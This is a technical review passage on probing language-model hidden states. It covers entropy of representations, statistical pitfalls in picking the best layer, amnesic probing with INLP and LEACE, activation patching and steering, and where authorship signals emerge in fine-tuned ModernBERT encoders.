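Four tokens with perpendicular vectors of equal length have an entropy of $\ln 4 = 1.39$, and four identical vectors have an entropy of 0. In Pythia, entropy dips strongly in the middle layers, and the dip deepens during training and is larger in bigger models. Entropy stays high throughout BERT and changes little with depth in Mamba. In Pythia-410M, entropy and the paper's other measures were strongly related to task scores across layers.

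This relation only weakly supports the explanation, because any two quantities that change smoothly with depth are likely to be related across the layers of one model. The main statistic, distance correlation, runs from 0 to 1, so it does not show whether higher or lower entropy goes with better scores. Intermediate layers also beat the last layer in BERT and Mamba, which have no comparable dip, so strong compression is not necessary for a middle layer to beat the last one.

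Entropy can be low even when the model has discarded nothing. If one of the four perpendicular vectors is 100 times as long as the other three, the entropy falls from 1.39 to about 0.003, but the other three are as distinct as before. Something like this may happen in real models. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one direction accounts for at least 90% of the variance between vectors, whereas in Llama-3.1-8B it takes 240 directions to account for half. *Layer by Layer* also traces the dip in entropy to the steps where a layer's output is added to the residual stream, which is where a very long vector would enter and remain.

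These tasks are most relevant to topic, because the clustering tasks mostly group texts by subject. None of them closely resembles grading a document's quality or identifying its author. Even for topic, the average over 32 tasks can mislead, since Odonnat and colleagues found that moving the probe to 60% depth helped with sentiment but generally not with topic.

### Choosing the best of many layers

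The more layers a researcher tests, the likelier it is that one of them looks good by chance. If a property is not decodable at all and each of $m$ independent tests has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^m$$

This is 56% for 16 layers and 81% for 32. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so their errors are correlated and the true figure is lower. If 32 layers behaved like four independent tests, the figure would be 19%.

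Choosing the best layer also inflates its score when the property is decodable. Suppose that probes at all 32 layers have a true accuracy of 70% and are tested on 200 documents, so each measured accuracy has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 32 scores exceeds the true accuracy by about 2.07 standard errors on average, and the best layer would appear to be 76.7% accurate. If the errors at every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.9, the excess would shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{1-0.9}$, to about 2.1 points. The curve would still have a peak, even though all layers are equally accurate.

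The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on a development set. With little data, researchers can use nested cross-validation instead. For each test fold, they choose the layer by cross-validation within the remaining folds, then evaluate it on the test fold.

A second remedy is to correct the significance test. The Bonferroni correction, which Huang and colleagues used for essay grades, multiplies the $p$-value by the number of layers. It is safe but too strict when layers are correlated, and with 32 layers it takes at least 639 shuffled runs to reach significance at the 5% level. A more efficient test uses the same shuffled labels at all layers, picks the best layer in each shuffled run, and compares the real highest score with the highest scores from those runs. This accounts for the correlation between layers.

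Researchers can also fix a relative depth before they look at the results. At 60% depth, they would probe layer 10 of 16 or layer 19 of 32. They then don't need to correct for the choice of layer, and can compare models of different sizes more easily. However, the chosen depth may suit one model family better than another, as it did for topic in Qwen3 and Llama3.

All three remedies help to establish that a property is decodable, or how well. A claim about where accuracy peaks also needs a comparison between layers. Suppose a probe at layer 12 labels 85.0% of 2,000 test documents correctly and a probe at layer 9 labels 84.4%. If 60 documents are labelled correctly only at layer 12 and 48 only at layer 9, the paired standard error of the gap is about 0.5 points. The 0.6-point gap is then only 1.2 standard errors, too little to place the peak at layer 12, and the evidence is weaker still because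 the researcher picked layer 12 for its high score. The researcher can estimate a range of plausible peaks by resampling the test documents many times and recording the best layer each time. That range reflects only the choice of test documents, so the researcher should also refit the probes with other training samples and random seeds.

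## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A probe can succeed by reading information that has no effect on the model's output. Hidden states almost always contain enough information to identify the whole text, and the rest of the model may ignore most of it. In Laubrock's study, for example, probes could often tell AI text from human text while the models' own answers were close to chance. A model uses a property if changing how the property is represented changes the output in the way expected for that property. Testing this requires an experiment that changes either the training task or the hidden states.

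### Properties that the training task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained recurrent networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one training set, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A comparison set of the same size had sentences in different tenses. They made similar pairs of training sets for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object, then probed the networks for each property. These are the probe accuracies, in percent, for the network that averages its states over the words. Guessing would give 50%.

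| Property | Initial word vectors | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Pretrained | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | Pretrained | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | Pretrained | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| Tense | Random | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | Random | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | Random | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Probe accuracy was nearly the same whether or not the property could help with the task. Much of that accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors, but even networks that started from random word vectors encoded the properties to some extent.

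In a second experiment, the task was to compare the first letters of two strings made of "a" and "b". Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. The probe's accuracy was lower in networks with smaller hidden states, which may have less room for such information.

These networks had narrow tasks. Topic and style are more likely to be useful to a language model, since both help predict the next word, but we still can't tell from probe accuracy alone whether the model uses them.

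### Removing a direction

The other approach is to edit the hidden states of a trained model. A linear probe with weight vector $w$ depends on a hidden state $h$ only through $h \cdot w$. To remove what the probe reads, we subtract the part of $h$ that lies along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Now $h' \cdot w = 0$ for every document. In the worked example with six documents, the probe at layer 9 had $w = (1, -1)$. Document A, about cooking, has the state (2, 1), and document D, about astronomy, has the state (1, 2). Since $h \cdot w$ is 1 for A and −1 for D, and $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 2$,

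$$A' = (2, 1) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1, -1) = (1.5,\ 1.5)$$

$$D' = (1, 2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1, -1) = (1.5,\ 1.5)$$

The two documents now have the same state. B and E also coincide at (3, 3), and C and F at (3.5, 3.5), so no classifier can recover the topic. The edit leaves the sum $h_1 + h_2$ unchanged for every document, so it preserves anything the model computes from the sum. In a real model with thousands of coordinates, removing one direction rarely works this well.

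### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used removal to test which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats the projection many times:

1. Fit a linear probe for the property, with one weight vector per class.
2. Project all of these vectors out of the hidden states.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always predicting the largest class.
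4. Pass the edited states to the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.

The method has two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, because any large edit can damage a model. The second adds the true labels back as extra input and fine-tunes the part of the model after the edit. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage.

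The table shows results for BERT's final hidden states. BERT had access to the words it was predicting, so it got 94% of them right before any removal. All figures except the number of directions are percentages:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal | Words right with labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
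| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

The probes easily beat the 59% accuracy of always predicting the larger class when identifying phrase boundaries, yet removing the boundary information slightly improved BERT's predictions. BERT apparently didn't use the information at this layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that it had done so in earlier layers. A version of the experiment that hid the word to be predicted supports this, because removing the information did the most damage in the middle layers.

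Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered performance by 32 points, while random removal lowered it by only 4, which is good evidence that BERT uses this information. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker, because INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions did almost as much damage.

Elazar and colleagues also found no correlation between probe accuracy and how much damage removing a property did. They tested only six properties, so a rank correlation would have to be about 0.9 to be significant. The phrase-boundary result is therefore better evidence that a model doesn't always use what a probe can read.

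Removal mattered most at different layers from those where probes did best. Probes for the 12 parts of speech were more than 80% accurate at every layer, but removal did by far the most damage at layer 11 of 12. After removal at any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. Some information must have remained in non-linear form, and later layers made it linearly readable again.

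### *Refit the Probe*

A common shortcut is to remove only the probe's own direction. *Refit the Probe* argues that this does not test whether the model needs the property, because the property can survive elsewhere. Suppose a model stores a label $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first coordinate. Projecting out that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a newly trained probe can read $y$ from the second coordinate. If the model uses the first coordinate, its performance collapses even though $y$ is still available. Its performance does not change if it uses the second, even though it depends on $y$.

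The paper tests this on five kinds of small networks trained to track a quantity through a sequence: whether the number of ones so far is odd, the product of a series of permutations, or the nesting depth of brackets. In 58 of 60 runs, removing one direction changed the accuracy of a newly trained probe by at most 0.02.

Each network's task was to output the quantity that the probe read, so it must have used some representation of that quantity. On the first two tasks, removing one direction eliminated at most 4.9% of the networks' accuracy, which would usually be taken, wrongly, to mean that they barely used the quantity. Removing up to 100 of 128 directions with INLP eliminated 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 4%.

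The objection is decisive against null results but has less force against positive ones. If removing a direction does far more damage than removing comparable random directions, the model does use something in that direction, even if a copy elsewhere could have served. But the paper is right that removing one direction can't show whether the model could manage without the property. Every removal study should include training a new probe on the edited states as a check, since this takes little effort.

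INLP also often left information that a probe could read. In the LSTMs that tracked odd and even counts, a new probe was still 86% accurate after 100 removals (chance is 50%). In larger pretrained models, probe accuracy fell to chance before the limit on removals in only 4 of 16 runs.

### More precise removal

*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same mean hidden state. With $K$ classes, removing $K-1$ well-chosen directions is therefore enough to stop any linear probe from reading the class. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, the paper's method removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360.

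LEACE makes the smallest edit that equalises the class means. It rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions that covary with the label, and undoes the rescaling. A simpler method, mean projection, projects out the differences between class means. In the worked example, the topic means at layer 9 differ by (2, −2), which is the direction removed above.

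Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with all three methods. The table gives the percentage of words right after removal, with the result for the same number of random directions in brackets:

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
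| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, random removal lowered performance more than targeted removal did for two of the three properties, so those drops are not evidence that BERT uses those two properties. The two precise methods support the original conclusion that BERT uses all three, but the effects were much smaller. Removing grammatical relations lowered performance by 7 to 15 points instead of 85.

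Random directions are a fairly weak control, because hidden states probably vary a lot along the differences between class means but not along most random directions. *Refit the Probe* therefore also tested random directions with about the same variance as the probe's direction. These did almost no damage, which makes the paper's positive results more convincing.

*LEACE* also applied precise removal to every layer of LLaMA 7B at once. Removing part-of-speech information raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random removal left it at 0.69. An older method with the same guarantee raised the loss to 3.24 because it also damaged other information.

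Even perfect removal by this standard leaves some information. Suppose one class has probe scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and every document in the other class scores 0. Both means are 0, but the document from the first class scores higher in three quarters of the cross-class pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the class means are equal. Non-linear probes may recover still more.

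### Patching and steering

Activation patching, which Laubrock used between two versions of a model, also works between two texts. It can replace a whole state or only its component along a probe's direction:

$$h'_{\text{target}} = h_{\text{target}} + \frac{(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}}) \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Patching the topic component of document C, whose state is (5, 2), into document D changes D's state from (1, 2) to (3, 0). D now has C's topic score of 3 but keeps its own sum, $h_1 + h_2 = 3$. If the model uses this direction for topic, the patch should make words such as "oven" more probable and "orbit" less probable.

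Steering adds a vector $v$ to the hidden state $h$ at strength $\alpha$, giving $h' = h + \alpha v$. It is closely related to removing a concept. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that, if the hidden states are standardised and uncorrelated, steering a concept out of a model is the same edit as LEACE.

| Method | If the output changes as predicted | If the output does not change |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The model uses something in the removed directions, provided that comparable random directions do less damage | The model does not need the property for this output, or it has another copy |
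| Patching | The replaced states carry information that affects the output; this is the property in question only if the texts or patched components differ in nothing else relevant | The model reads the property at another position or layer, or not at all |
| Steering | The direction can influence the output, but the model may not normally rely on it | The direction, layer or strength was wrong, or the model does not use the property |

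A change in the output after an edit does not show that the model uses what the probe reads if other edits would cause the same change. When Huang and colleagues steered essay grades, for instance, directions for the wrong criterion raised the grade almost as much as the direction for the right one. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can affect several features at once, and they cite Makelov and colleagues, who showed that an edit can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

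Patching experiments show that probes can detect information a model does not use and miss information it does use. In image models trained to count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probes could read the count from object positions in the last layer, but patching those positions no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching them did change the answer, although probes could recover little about the count there. In Chameleon-7B, an image-and-text model, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that probes did equally well at all layers but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5, so equal probe performance across layers does not imply that all layers matter equally.

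### Side effects of edits

An edit can change more than its target. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured this in BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". The number of "boy" determines the verb, and the number of "keys" should not matter. After editing the number of the subject, they used separately trained probes to measure completeness (how fully the target changed) and selectivity (how little the other noun's number changed). This selectivity is not the measure that Hewitt and Liang use for control tasks. Both scores run from 0 to 1:

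| Edit at the last layer | Type | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches singular and plural, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | Switches singular and plural, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| INLP | Removes number | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | Removes number | 0.30 | 0.78 |

No method did well on both measures at every layer. Canby and colleagues still defend intervention, because earlier critics had mainly studied removing a property, and switching it to another value was far more complete than removing it. They suggest that removal has a basic problem, because the subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural, so states with number removed may resemble nothing that the model normally processes.

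This problem may also affect their measurements. They trained the probes that measure completeness on unedited states, so those probes may respond unpredictably to states without grammatical number, which could partly explain the low removal scores. Side effects like those on the other noun are a more serious concern for documents. An edit using a direction learned from quality scores would probably change topic as well, unless the scores were balanced within each topic.

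A direction that affects the output can still combine features the model uses with features it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions) to split a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B into features. Only 12 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. In repeated tests, removing shared features changed 10.5% of the answers on average, compared with 5.9% for an equal number of features aligned only with the probe and 1.0% for random features.

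Part of this gap comes from the design, because the shared features were chosen partly for how sensitive the answer was to them. The features aligned only with the probe also had a larger effect than random ones, so they are not just information that a probe can read. The result is mainly a reason not to rely on a probe's weights alone to identify the features a model uses.

### Authorship in ModernBERT

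Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, compared the authorship information a probe can decode with the authorship information the model uses. They fine-tuned all their models from ModernBERT, an encoder with 149 million parameters, on the same scholarly papers with the same loss. Each training example has an anchor passage, a passage from another paper by the same team, and a passage by a different team in the same field. Training makes the anchor more similar to the same team's passage than to the other team's.

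The models differ in how they calculate similarity. With mean pooling, the model averages the token vectors of each passage and takes the cosine similarity of the two averages. With late interaction, it compares the passages token by token. For each token $i$ of the anchor $a$, it finds the most similar token $j$ in the other passage $p$, and adds up these similarities:

$$s(a, p) = \sum_i \max_j \cos(h^a_i, h^p_j)$$

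A third model averages neighbouring pairs of tokens before comparing them. The table includes E5, a general text encoder without this training, as a control. Recall@20 is the share of correct passages that a model places among the 20 most similar:

| Model | Recall@20 | Best $R^2$ for average word length | First layer with recovery above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 0.121 | 0.575 | 10 |
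| Late interaction, single tokens | 0.485 | 0.580 | 16 |
| Late interaction, pairs of tokens | 0.497 | 0.579 | 15 |
| E5 | 0.167 | 0.576 | – |

In the probing and patching experiments, the mean-pooling model also combined layers using learned weights. Earlier work had found that such weights made little difference to retrieval.

#### Probes and patching

The probes were linear regressions that predicted style features such as word length, punctuation and the frequency of function words. They gave nearly identical results for all the fine-tuned models at every layer, despite the four-fold difference in retrieval. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the models differ in how they use stylistic information rather than in whether they encode it.

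This conclusion applies only to the style features that the probes predicted, not to author identity. The probes used averages over tokens, and simple features such as the frequency of "the" are easy to read from these averages in almost any encoder. The best $R^2$ for that feature was 0.496 in all four models. The probes may therefore be insensitive to what fine-tuning changed. A probe that identified the team of authors could have given a different layer curve for each model.

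In the patching experiment, the researchers ran each model on the passage by the other team, replaced its hidden states at one layer with those from the same-team passage, and then ran the remaining layers. Recovery is the share of cases in which the model still ranks the same-team passage first, and chance is 0.5. Recovery rose above 0.75 at layer 10 with mean pooling and at layers 15 and 16 with late interaction. They interpret these layers as the point where the model consolidates its information about authorship.

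The layer numbers may show when unpatched information stops overwriting the patched information, rather than when authorship first becomes available. If the patch had replaced all of a passage's hidden states, the later layers would have computed the same result as for the same-team passage, and recovery would have been almost complete at every layer. But recovery was near or below chance in the early layers, so the patch must have left some of the original information in place, and the paper's definition does not specify which.

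#### The gradient argument

Kulumba and colleagues had predicted the difference in depth from how each similarity score trains the encoder. With mean pooling over $m$ tokens, the gradient for token $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial h^a_j} = \frac{1}{m} \cdot \frac{\partial \cos(\bar{h}^a, \bar{h}^p)}{\partial \bar{h}^a}$$

where $\bar{h}^a$ and $\bar{h}^p$ are the averages. The right-hand side is the same for every token, so the score pushes a comma and a rare word in the same direction by the same amount. The encoder has to arrange its states so that information about authorship survives averaging. With late interaction, only the tokens that form the best matches receive a gradient. The encoder can keep refining individual tokens into the upper layers, and so, the argument goes, it consolidates later.

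The first half of the argument explains why averaging could make the task harder. But the information only has to survive averaging at the end of the network, so it is unclear why this should affect the encoder as early as layer 10. The gradient for late interaction is also less selective than the paper suggests. By the formula for $s(a,p)$, every anchor token has a best match and therefore receives a gradient, so only tokens in the other passage can go without one.

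Training checkpoints fit the predicted difference better. With mean pooling, recovery rose at layer 15 after 3,000 steps and at layer 9 by the end of training. With late interaction, recovery briefly appeared at layers 5 to 10, possibly because the model was matching identical words, then moved to layer 19 and above by step 5,000.

The patching results come from 148 triplets of passages of about 130 tokens and from a single pretrained encoder. For each model, only the triplets it already ranked correctly counted, which left 28 to 33 in the hardest of three groups. Kulumba and colleagues consider this enough to establish the gap of about six layers, but not the difference between the two kinds of late interaction.

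Averaging also can't fully explain the mean-pooling model's poor retrieval, because E5 averages its tokens too and had a higher Recall@20 without any training on authorship. The mean-pooling model's training probably contributed, but neither the style probes nor the patching identifies which aspect of it mattered.
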